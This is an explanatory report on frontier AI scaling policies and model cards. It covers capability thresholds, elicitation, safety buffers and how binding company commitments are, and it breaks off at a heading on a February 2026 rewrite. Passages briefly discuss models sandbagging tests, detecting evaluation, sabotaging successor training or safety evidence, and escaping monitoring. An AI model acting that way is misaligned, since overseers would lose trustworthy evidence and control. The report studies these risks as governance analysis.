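# Responsible scaling policies and model-card transparency as instruments of frontier AI governance

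## What these instruments are and where they came from

A scaling policy is a document in which an AI company sets out in advance which abilities would make one of its models dangerous, and what it will do before it trains or releases a model that has them. The best-known examples come from frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The most common abilities in these policies are helping to build biological weapons, enabling serious cyberattacks, and automating AI research. Developers usually set a level for each ability, called a capability threshold. Once a model reaches that level, the company is committed to stronger safeguards: filters against misuse, limits on access, monitoring inside the company, and tighter protection of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy and run).

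Developers make their commitments in the policy and publish the evidence in a model card or system card. A model card is a short standard document on a model's purpose, testing and limits. A system card is its much longer descendant, which a frontier developer publishes with a new model and which includes the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. Since February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has also had to publish a periodic Risk Report on all the models its policy covers. Outside groups use this material to compare companies. Transparency indexes, such as the Foundation Model Transparency Index, score how much each developer discloses, using a fixed list of indicators. Other scorecards, such as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), also grade the quality of safety practices.

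### The model card

Model cards predate responsible scaling policies and were not created to address catastrophic risk. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018, also cited as 2019) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that developers release each trained model with a one- or two-page record. Most of them worked at Google, and they had face recognition, hiring and policing in mind. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. Such faults came to light only after the systems were in use and the people they failed had complained. A card that broke accuracy down by sex, age or skin type would let buyers see these faults beforehand.

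One of the two worked examples in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) was a classifier that detects toxic comments. Its first version performed badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and a later version did much better. The paper therefore recommended a new card with every release. The idea spread widely. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) covered about 32,000 cards and found that having one moderately increased a model's downloads.

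Mitchell and her colleagues acknowledged that a model card is only as accurate as its writers are honest. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading ones, so they wanted third-party audits and adversarial testing as well.

### From one policy to twelve

The scaling policy came five years later, from people with a different concern. METR, a research organisation then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, developed the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September, a week before METR published its own explanation, and credited ARC Evals with the idea. Because Anthropic titled its document "Responsible Scaling Policy", that term, or RSP, now usually refers to Anthropic's policy, while "scaling policy" refers to such policies in general.

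In METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) the definition has two halves: what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its present protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to go on deploying or scaling until those protections improve. METR wanted a policy to cover five things:

- limits (which observations would show that scaling had become unsafe);
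- protections (which measures the developer needs to contain the risk);
- evaluation (how it will catch the warning signs in time);
- response (whether it is ready to pause);
- accountability (how others can verify that it is doing what it promised, and how it will change the policy).

METR illustrates the logic with a model that could walk a would-be terrorist through the laboratory protocols for a pandemic agent. Its developer would need to ensure that no user could get that help and that nobody could steal the weights and run the model without restrictions. If the developer couldn't block the help, it would have to keep the model out of use, even among its own staff. If it couldn't secure the weights, it would have to protect them as well as it could and build no more models with such abilities until its security was good enough.

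Anthropic turned this into a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. It put a chess program at level 1 and its own models of the day at level 2. Level 3 was for models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse over what a search engine or textbook offers, or that show some low-level autonomy. Anthropic left level 4 undefined. "ASL-3" has since come to mean the security and deployment safeguards for level 3, which Anthropic first activated in May 2025. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement for the British government, calls the commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment perhaps the most notable part of the policy, and stresses that the company was adopting the policy unilaterally. Anthropic hoped that others would follow, and that competition would then push companies to solve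 safety problems so that they could keep scaling.

*Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) records that the UK government encouraged developers to publish their safety policies before the summit it hosted at Bletchley on 1 and 2 November 2023. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) dates OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to later in 2023 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework to 2024. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says its members wrote separate documents for these dangers because conventional risk management may not be adequate.

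At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to a set of voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, AGORA's copy) commits each company to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, with thresholds at which a model's risk would be intolerable unless mitigated. Each company also agrees not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation can keep its risk below the thresholds. The companies promised to be open about how they carry this out, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. The UK government's page for the commitments (2024) shows that more organisations had joined by February 2025, and METR counts four of them.

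| What the company had published by the end of 2025 | Among the original sixteen | Among the four that joined later |
|---|---|---|
| A scaling policy | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA |
| A related document only | IBM, Samsung | none |
| No safety framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, Minimax |

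The sorting follows METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Only three of the sixteen had detailed policies before Seoul, according to the first edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from August 2024. The March 2025 edition listed twelve companies with policies, and the December 2025 edition listed the same twelve. The newest count, in Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI last updated in March 2026, is also Anthropic and eleven others. So nearly all the growth came in the months around the French summit's deadline, which seems to have prompted much of it, and then the growth stopped.

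Twelve is also a generous count, because only nine of the policies in METR's December comparison contain capability thresholds; those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA do not. Cohere's policy is largely about matters such as malware, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. Companies that build products on top of frontier models publish safety policies even less consistently. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined thirty AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) and found that fifteen referred to some kind of safety framework, while ten had no such documentation.

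### How a published promise is supposed to reduce risk

A document that a company writes and can rewrite itself could, in theory, make people safer under three conditions. Its promises must be specific enough for a reader to tell a breach from compliance. The company must disclose enough for someone to check. And someone, whether a regulator, a customer, the press or the company's own staff, must be able to impose consequences for a breach. All three are necessary, so a good policy with poor disclosure may achieve no more than a poor policy.

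The most common fault in these policies is vagueness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of the twelve policies, found commitments so vague that a reader can't predict what a company will decide or establish afterwards whether it kept its word. Much of this vagueness is a choice, not just a result of the immature science of testing, because a company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54% in that assessment, three times the median. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) similarly criticizes companies for setting thresholds ad hoc and with little justification. Yet the Seoul signatories had agreed that outsiders or insiders must be able to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold.

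A precise promise is also no use if nobody outside the company can see whether it was kept. The version history of Anthropic's policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 account of where the company fell short in the first year. It finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. More seriously, some of its tests lacked basic elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do. Testers who let a model answer only once, without reasoning step by step, may conclude that it lacks an ability it has. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and perhaps they did. But readers learned of the lapses and their assessed risk from the company itself, and a less candid developer could have disclosed neither.

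Developers may face no consequences even when they visibly break a commitment. At Bletchley, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. When the magazine asked the responsible ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough given this, the ministry said the Seoul agreements spoke for themselves.

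Reputation can supply some of the missing penalty for breaking a commitment. Williams and Freund argue that a company which had promised to pause, and then deployed a model without adequate protections, would have drawn heavy public scrutiny and possibly a regulator's attention. How well this deters a company depends on whether it can withdraw the promise first. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) takes the most pessimistic view. It argues that developers design the commitments, define the risks, choose the evaluation criteria and revise all of these on their own authority, and that when one developer relaxes its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow. The Future of Life Institute's graders reached a similar but milder conclusion in the summer of 2026. They found that companies were publishing fuller frameworks that still had "weak teeth", sometimes because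 they lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clarity about who decides.

METR wrote in 2023 that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. It reworded that passage a month after publication because readers worried that it was offering scaling policies as a substitute for regulation. The worry was widespread at the time. *What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)?*, a LessWrong explainer, lists the objections that such policies relieve the pressure for regulation, shift the burden of proof onto people concerned about safety, and amount to a promissory note. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic defended the policies in *RSPs are pauses done right*. He argued that campaigners for a general pause had no coherent policy to offer, whereas a rule that a developer may scale only if its model passes certain evaluations was concrete and available.

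METR also saw a use for the policies that doesn't depend on any single company keeping its word. By putting them into practice, developers would find out which tests work, outsiders would criticise the results, and regulators would inherit both the methods and people who knew how to apply them. This part of the theory has held up fairly well, since legislators in California, New York and the European Union have built on the policies.

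Competition is the harder problem, because the policies could increase the risk if careful developers slow down and careless ones don't. METR proposed an escape clause for this case. A developer that judged its rivals' progress unacceptably dangerous, and had exhausted other remedies, could continue if it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Much of the later argument is about marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that already posed by other developers' models. A company can think its own model is dangerous in absolute terms and still conclude that releasing it changes little. That may be true, but a company under commercial pressure would like to reach that conclusion, which is a good reason to have someone else check the reasoning.

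### Why outsiders work from developers' own documents

Checking is difficult because the developer holds nearly everything a checker would need: the weights, versions of the model from before safeguards were added, the raw test results and the details of its own security. It may also use a model internally for some time before announcing it. An outsider with an ordinary account can test little beyond the finished product.

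Governments can see more, but they don't necessarily share what they learn. A June 2026 US executive order invited developers to let federal officials examine their most capable models as much as 30 days ahead of release, though no company had to agree. In September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the framework for these reviews was confidential, and that neither the administration nor the companies had to publish the results or even say whether a company had taken part.

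That leaves outsiders dependent on the policies, the cards and the Risk Reports. External review, in which an outside body publishes its judgement of a developer's own risk assessment, would reduce this dependence, but version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP requires the company to obtain such a review only in narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund, who on balance came to favour that version, still concluded that the company would in effect be judging its own work.

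Some of the people who run these companies now say the documents come too late as well. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that Responsible Scaling Policies and Preparedness Frameworks were useful in their time but dealt mainly with the deployment of completed models, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed that every frontier developer give a team of third-party evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they can verify safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training. Anthropic has committed to this. These evaluators could read the test results behind a system card, which ordinary readers have to take on trust.

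## Capability thresholds, tests and the safeguards they call for

A capability threshold, the tests for it and the safeguards that follow are often less closely connected than they first appear. Help with chemical and biological weapons is a good example to trace through all three, because METR lists biological weapons among the threats that scaling policies most often cover, and the three best-known developers describe the danger in similar terms.

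Those descriptions are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version 3.1). OpenAI (2026) still called its framework the foundation of its approach in May. It rates a capability "High" if it significantly worsens an existing danger and "Critical" if it could create an unprecedented one. Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In April 2026 it added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe. Rijo (2026) gives the wording of both tiers in *Google raises security to level 2+*.

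### Help with chemical and biological weapons

| Threshold | Who gets help | To do what | Compared with | What the company then does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain, and deploy, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | No stated baseline | Maintains or improves its ASL-3 protections |
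| Anthropic, novel weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Design and deploy a new weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19, without the world-leading specialist it would otherwise have to recruit | The best AI models of 2023 | Extends protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advises policymakers on the most worrying threats |
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 | Secures the model, and adds safeguards against misuse before release |
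| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody at all | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or (the model alone, connected to equipment) carry out the whole engineering or synthesis cycle | No stated baseline | Halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google, tracked level | Actors with low to medium resources | Carry out attacks that do significant but not severe harm | A world without generative AI | Applies mitigations in proportion |
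| Google, critical level | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI | Applies mitigations, argues in a safety case that the remaining risk is acceptable, and tightens security |

A fixed baseline captures the cumulative effect of small improvements. If a company instead compared each new model with whatever was on the market a month earlier, every release could pass as a small step, and none would cross the threshold however large the total gain became. A fixed baseline also means that a model can cross the threshold even when a rival's model already offers the same help, which gives rise to arguments about marginal risk.

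The lower thresholds of Anthropic and OpenAI concern nearly the same kind of person, someone with some scientific training who wants to make a type of weapon that already exists. Their upper thresholds differ more. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from 2025, the upper threshold concerned the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Since a revision in May 2026, it has concerned any team that can afford to hire skilled people but can't find one of the few hundred specialists in the world who know how to do the hardest part. OpenAI's upper threshold, called Critical, includes a case in which no human needs to intervene.

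Google defines its threshold by the resulting harm and says little about the attacker's skills. Everyone ultimately cares about harm, but testers can't observe expected harm in a laboratory, so they have to estimate it from scenarios with an imagined attacker, a plan and some steps at which the model would help. Google also still includes nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI moved these to a research list in 2025, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and Anthropic now names only chemical and biological weapons in its thresholds.

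Companies have to test for these thresholds indirectly, because a direct test would mean asking people to build a weapon. OpenAI divides the making of a biological weapon into five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and asks the model for the sensitive knowledge each stage requires, including how to troubleshoot laboratory work. It also tests whether the model can use relevant tools, for instance to order precursor materials online. These tests run automatically, and each has a preset score that indicates the model may have reached the threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, then reviews the results. It can conclude that the threshold has or hasn't been crossed, or ask for a "deep dive", such as probing by human experts or a study in a real laboratory. The company's leadership makes the final decision.

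Anthropic has used a similar mixture. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to METR, it ran uplift trials, which compare how well novices do with and without the model's help. It also tested how much of the work of acquiring a pathogen the model could automate, and how accurately it answered a public biology benchmark's questions. According to The AZB's *Google DeepMind Launches AI Bioresilience Program*, Google DeepMind combines expert attempts to misuse Gemini with controlled studies of whether it helps people past the barriers that now stop them. Uplift trials come closest to measuring whether a model would help a novice cause harm, because a model can answer every question about a procedure correctly and still leave a novice unable to carry it out. But they are slow and expensive, so a company that releases a model every few months will be tempted to rely on the automated tests.

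Anthropic no longer specifies in its policy which tests are decisive, saying that it can't yet describe them in much detail in advance. It asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is low. This is reasonable given how quickly tests go out of date, but it gives outsiders less to hold the company to.

Once a model reaches the threshold, the company has to keep dangerous help away from the wrong users. In October 2024 Anthropic described four planned layers of safeguards. Access controls would decide which version of the safeguards each user gets, so that a vetted biosecurity laboratory could have looser filters than the public. Classifiers, which are separate AI models trained to recognise dangerous content, would check each question and answer in real time, updating their results as the answer appeared word by word. Slower and more thorough monitoring would look at conversations afterwards.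 A response team would patch new jailbreaks, the tricks by which users get around a model's restrictions. These layers became the core of ASL-3, together with payments to outsiders who find jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that by October 2026 the company had, by its own assessment, completed a goal of finding jailbreaks internally at least as well as all its paid outsiders together.

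OpenAI sorts its safeguards against malicious users by which of three claims they support: that the model refuses to help and can't be persuaded otherwise, that monitors will catch anyone it does help before the harm grows too large, or that the people with access won't misuse it. Its committee must then find that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Google's test is whether the remaining risk is "acceptable". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the 2025 text, objects that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, and concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment". The objection applies to some degree to all three companies, which describe the kind of filter to expect but not how often an attacker may get past it before they consider it inadequate.

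Filters don't protect against theft of the weights. Developers often describe their security against it on a scale from RAND, an American research institute. Its five security levels rise with the attacker that a company could keep out:

- level 1: amateurs;
- level 2: professional hackers looking for an easy target;
- level 3: criminal syndicates and insiders;
- level 4: the routine operations of leading state agencies;
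- level 5: those agencies' top-priority operations.

Google now recommends Security Level 2+ for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, explains that this is RAND's level 2 with added measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Anthropic thinks the whole industry would probably need something like level 4 once models can help with novel weapons, but for itself it promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3. In 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 must stop. It reasoned that an unguarded model is more likely to reach large numbers of people through a universal jailbreak, a single trick that works on almost any question, than through theft. That may well be right for novices, but theft seems a much more plausible route for a well-funded team seeking a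 novel weapon, and Anthropic's recommendation for the industry reflects this.

### Elicitation and the safety buffer

Test results can depend heavily on elicitation, including how many attempts testers allow. Suppose a model solves a difficult laboratory problem in 20% of attempts. Testers who allow one attempt will usually conclude that the model can't solve it. An attacker who allows ten independent attempts has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting at least one correct answer, though he still has to recognise which answer is right.

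Testers should therefore try to imitate a determined attacker when they elicit a model's abilities. OpenAI tests models at their most powerful settings, with the best available scaffolding (software that lets a model plan, use tools and check its work). It uses a version of the model that rarely refuses, because a refusal would conceal the ability. If the company plans to release the weights, testers should also retrain the model for the dangerous task, as an attacker could. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, since someone may later find a better technique. Sandbagging, in which a model does worse in a test than it would in real use, is a harder problem. OpenAI responds by either finding an elicitation method that overcomes it or assuming a cautious upper limit on what the model can do.

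Google normally has to assume that outsiders will try harder than its own testers did to bring out a dangerous ability. It makes an exception for AI research, because few outsiders will put more effort into speeding up AI research than Google does. So for that threshold it can also look at how much its models are speeding up its own work.

The other precaution is a safety buffer, a gap between the level of ability that sets off an alarm and the level that is dangerous. A company needs one because it doesn't test continuously, and the model may improve between tests. The first version of Anthropic's policy had a three-month interval between tests and a 6x buffer. The October 2024 version called for a test whenever effective compute (the computing power that goes into a model, adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold, or after six months of accumulated post-training improvements.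 A developer that triples its computing power and makes its algorithms three times as efficient has increased effective compute ninefold.

The buffer must be larger than the growth in effective compute between two tests, as the 6x buffer and the fourfold trigger illustrate. Suppose a model with 600 units of effective compute would be dangerous. With a 6x buffer, the testers design an alarm that a model with 100 units would set off. A model with 99 units just passes. The next test comes after a fourfold increase, at 396 units, and the alarm goes off while the model is still below the dangerous level by a factor of about 1.5. With a buffer of only 3x, the alarm would be at 200 units. A model with 199 units would pass, and the next test would come at 796 units, so the developer would learn of the danger only after building a dangerous model.

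Calendar intervals are riskier because their safety depends on the pace of progress. If effective compute grows ninefold in a year, it grows about 1.7 times in three months and three times in six, both within a 6x buffer. If progress doubles in speed, effective compute grows ninefold in six months, and the model with 99 units reaches 891 before anyone tests it again. The fourfold trigger would still work, since the developer would have to test after about four months.

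This arithmetic requires converting a dangerous ability into units of compute, and no one knows how to do that. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that in one area it had not designed its tests to establish the 6x buffer and had relied on observation and rough predictions. It dropped the fixed number, along with a rule that testers should use 1% of compute on elicitation, and instead required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold. Google uses a buffer with no fixed number, setting an "alert threshold" somewhat below each critical level to warn that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. It may test more often if progress speeds up. The fixed points in Anthropic's current policy are publications, namely a Risk Report every three to six months and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

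### When AI speeds up AI research

Unlike weapons thresholds, which concern what a user might do, the threshold for automated AI research concerns what happens inside the company. Anthropic gives it special weight because faster AI progress could bring on all the other dangers very quickly. Under version 3.4 of the policy, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that is probably linked to the automation of research.

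Anthropic defines the acceleration as a doubled rate of progress, meaning two years of normal progress in one year. In its example, computing power grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold effective scale-up. These gains compound, so a year at the doubled rate brings a scale-up of about 81x (9 × 9).

Doubling the overall rate of progress, from 9x a year to 81x, is a much higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity. If AI tools made each researcher twice as productive, and this doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, algorithms would improve ninefold in a year instead of threefold. Computing power would still grow threefold, because better researchers don't build data centres any faster. The total would be 3 × 9 = 27x, or one and a half times the normal rate. Even this estimate is generous, because researchers also need computing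 power for their experiments and may have to wait for it. If doubled productivity sped up algorithmic progress by only half, the total would be about 16x, or one and a quarter times the normal rate. To reach 81x with computing power growing as usual, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold in a year, which is three times their normal speed.

The first wording of this threshold in 2026 referred to compressing two years of the progress of 2018–2024 into one, which readers could take to mean either progress or productivity. Anthropic settled on progress in April. In July it addressed a case in which progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI tools, but the tools kept it at ninefold. The tools have doubled the rate compared with the world without them, but progress is no faster than in the past. Anthropic decided that this doesn't count. Progress must be twice as fast as both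 the rate Anthropic would have expected and the fastest rate it has seen, over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation is substantially responsible and that the trend will lead to further acceleration.

Anthropic says the threshold should capture the onset of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", and the July decision makes sense for that purpose. But under this definition, a company could hand most of its research to AI systems, and depend on them enough to alarm many people, without meeting the threshold, as long as overall progress stayed steady and the models couldn't quite replace everyone. The definition also lets Anthropic act on either an observed or an expected doubling. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company said it had met the threshold based on what it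 expected from future models.

OpenAI uses both kinds of measure. A model reaches its High level if its effect on productivity is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. The Critical level concerns the whole process. It is reached if OpenAI has an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, or if a generational improvement in models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and this pace lasts for several months. OpenAI calls the second criterion a lagging indicator. Three months at that pace would produce fifteen months of progress at the 2024 rate, so by the time OpenAI could confirm the change, its models would be a year ahead of the old pace.

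Google also has two levels, but it doesn't define them with multiples as Anthropic and OpenAI do. The lower level applies when a model has helped accelerate AI progress substantially from historical rates. The higher level applies when a model can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost.

The responses vary even more than the definitions. OpenAI's framework calls only for stronger security at the High threshold, and for a halt at Critical until the company has worked out adequate safeguards. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, outside review, and complete logs of important AI development work, which AI systems would search for signs of trouble. It recommends that the industry go further, with security at about RAND's level 4 and controls strong enough to stop even a malicious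 chief executive from using the models to cause a catastrophe. It says it can't commit to these recommendations on its own.

### Why companies say "cannot rule out"

Companies increasingly say they cannot rule out that a model is above a capability threshold, and the way testing works makes this uncertainty likely. A low score is reassuring only if the testers elicited everything the model could do. Because the tests use substitute tasks, a high score doesn't show that the model could do the real one. These limits mattered little when models failed even the easy tests, but a model that passes all of them and has never helped anyone make a weapon could be on either side of the threshold. One reason Anthropic gave for rewriting its policy in February 2026 was that the available biology tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one, as TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria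 politica di sicurezza* (2026) reports.

The same thing had happened with AI research. That February Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of the two research thresholds then in force, which concerned entry-level research work. Anthropic added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, and had already committed to writing one for every later model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

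A company is usually right to add safeguards before it has conclusive evidence that a model is dangerous. Even a fairly small chance of danger can justify the expense, because people may die if a dangerous model lacks strong safeguards, while putting them on a harmless model costs money and annoys some users. Under OpenAI's framework, work on safeguards starts when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. Google DeepMind (2025) also applies some mitigations before a model reaches a critical level.

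OpenAI's unreleased model Astra received the two verdicts in turn. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in cyberattacks. While this assessment was still preliminary, the company restricted the model's access to networks and tools and paused activities that didn't meet the tighter controls, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September OpenAI had more evidence and concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold. The precaution had served as a buffer for the twenty-five days between the two assessments. Such safeguards can use a lot of compute. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about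 20% of compute.

A threshold becomes less informative, however, when companies treat models as if they had crossed it. Outsiders learn that a company is worried, but not whether the danger is real, and it is hard to persuade a government to act when a model may or may not have crossed the threshold. It also matters who bears the burden of proof. Under Anthropic's rule of October 2024, the company had to show that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold, so uncertainty counted against the model. Under version 3.4, the company discusses in its Risk Report whether it believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds, and the threshold for automated research is met only if the company determines that it is. Uncertainty no longer has a fixed consequence. Anthropic may still act on its doubts, as it did with the sabotage reports, but the rule gives it more room not to.

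### Misaligned models and models the public never sees

The dangers discussed so far come from people or from speed. A misaligned model, which pursues aims its developer didn't intend, could do harm without a malicious user. How dangerous it is depends on its abilities, its tendencies and where the company uses it.

One of Anthropic's thresholds depends partly on how an AI system is used. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are moderately good at acting on their own and at subterfuge. Such systems could plausibly commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the chance of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a model might interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its own safety. The developer should make a strong argument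 that no such sabotage will happen. At first it can argue that the model isn't capable enough. Later it will need evidence about the model's tendencies, restrictions on what the model can reach, and people or systems checking its work.

In April 2026, Google merged its earlier, exploratory thresholds for misalignment with those for AI research and added a tracked level called Stealth and Situational Awareness. Situational awareness is a model's ability to detect its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested. Google can still deploy a model at this level if it judges the model very unlikely to have the harmful tendencies that would make the ability dangerous. That judgment relies heavily on measuring tendencies in a model that may be able to detect the measurement.

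OpenAI has no tracked category for misalignment. It lists sandbagging, undermining safeguards, long-range autonomy and self-replication as research categories because it considers these threats too poorly understood to set thresholds for. High cyber ability is the only threshold in its table that explicitly calls for safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. The reasoning is that a model able to break into well-defended computers could also escape OpenAI's own monitoring. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the attention to internal use, which the previous version barely addressed, but finds the proposed safeguards against misalignment inadequate.

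Whether a safeguard covers internal use depends on when the rule takes effect. Google fully assesses a new model before its first external release. It requires mitigations against misuse of a model's weapons or cyber abilities only for external release, while those for AI research and misalignment also apply to high-risk internal use. Google requires neither set for further development, but it does require security for the weights. OpenAI's framework covers powerful AI agents that only its own staff use. During development, it requires security for High models and full safeguards for Critical ones. Anthropic must include an internal model in its Risk Report if the model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those it has reported before. This includes, at a minimum, any model that does large-scale research with full autonomy. If Anthropic determines between reports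 that it has such a model, it must publish an analysis within thirty days.

A thirty-day allowance for publication is generous when a company may be using a model internally from its first day. OpenAI has moved towards earlier protection. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, announced stronger monitoring and security for its research environments. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, set out separate protections for each stage: sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against both misuse and misalignment after release.

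### The other large developers

Policies at other large companies follow the same pattern, with some important omissions. The table uses METR's December 2025 comparison. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Company | Dangers covered | How it grades a model | Conditions for halting development | Commitment to full elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | Moderate, high or critical, by how much it helps with listed threat scenarios | Yes | Yes |
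| xAI | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control | Mainly by scores on benchmarks | No | No |
| Microsoft | CBRN; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy, including AI research | Low, medium, high or critical, by qualitative judgement | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | CBRN; cyberattacks; automated AI research | By whether it crosses a critical threshold | No | Yes |

xAI and Microsoft illustrate a trade-off between thresholds that are easy to check and thresholds that describe the danger itself. xAI uses benchmark scores, which are only a proxy for the danger, and a low score may mean little without a commitment to elicitation. Microsoft's High level for weapons, for instance, covers a model that gives someone with a scientific education meaningful help to develop and deliver a known weapon, or gives an expert such help with a new one, but Microsoft has to decide what counts as "meaningful".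 Meta's omission of AI research is striking, given how much importance its rivals attach to it. Cyberattacks, by contrast, appear in all four policies. OpenAI and Google set thresholds for them, but the current version of Anthropic's policy does not.

Several large developers seem to have no scaling policy. Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, which signed the Seoul commitments, are missing from METR's list of twelve, as are DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Absence from the list is weak evidence, since these companies may have internal rules that they don't publish. Gaps in coverage matter because an attacker who can't get help from Claude or Gemini can try another model. Google warns in its framework that some mitigations do society much less good unless every relevant developer adopts them.

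## What developers bind themselves to and how they can change it

Some clauses of a scaling policy bind a company much more firmly than others. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four kinds of clauses, ranging from duties that apply regardless of what rivals do to advice for the whole industry.

| Strength of the clause | Phrase from Anthropic's policy | What would count as a breach |
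|---|---|---|
| Unconditional duty | "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | Letting more than six months pass without a report |
| Duty that depends on competitors | "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" | Carrying on without a strong safety argument while believing it is well ahead |
| Public goal | "These are not hard commitments but rather public goals" | Nothing, as long as Anthropic reports that it missed the goal |
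| Recommendation to others | "A frontier developer should make a strong argument" | Nothing, as long as Anthropic discusses whether it meets the recommendation |

Anthropic's unconditional duties are mostly about publication and procedure. It must issue its reports on time, show the unredacted text to at least 200 employees, commission an outside check of its procedures about once a year, and avoid contracts that stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. A company could do all of this and still release a very dangerous model, provided it described the danger. The main exception is the promise to "maintain or improve on" the ASL-3 protections against help with known types of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic doesn't promise that these protections will succeed, since it can't guarantee how they will hold up against attackers who keep adapting.

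OpenAI's framework makes safeguards a condition of going ahead at its High and Critical levels. A separate clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival goes ahead without comparable ones, so these duties also depend on what competitors do. Google expresses its security levels as recommendations.

### The rewrite of February 2026

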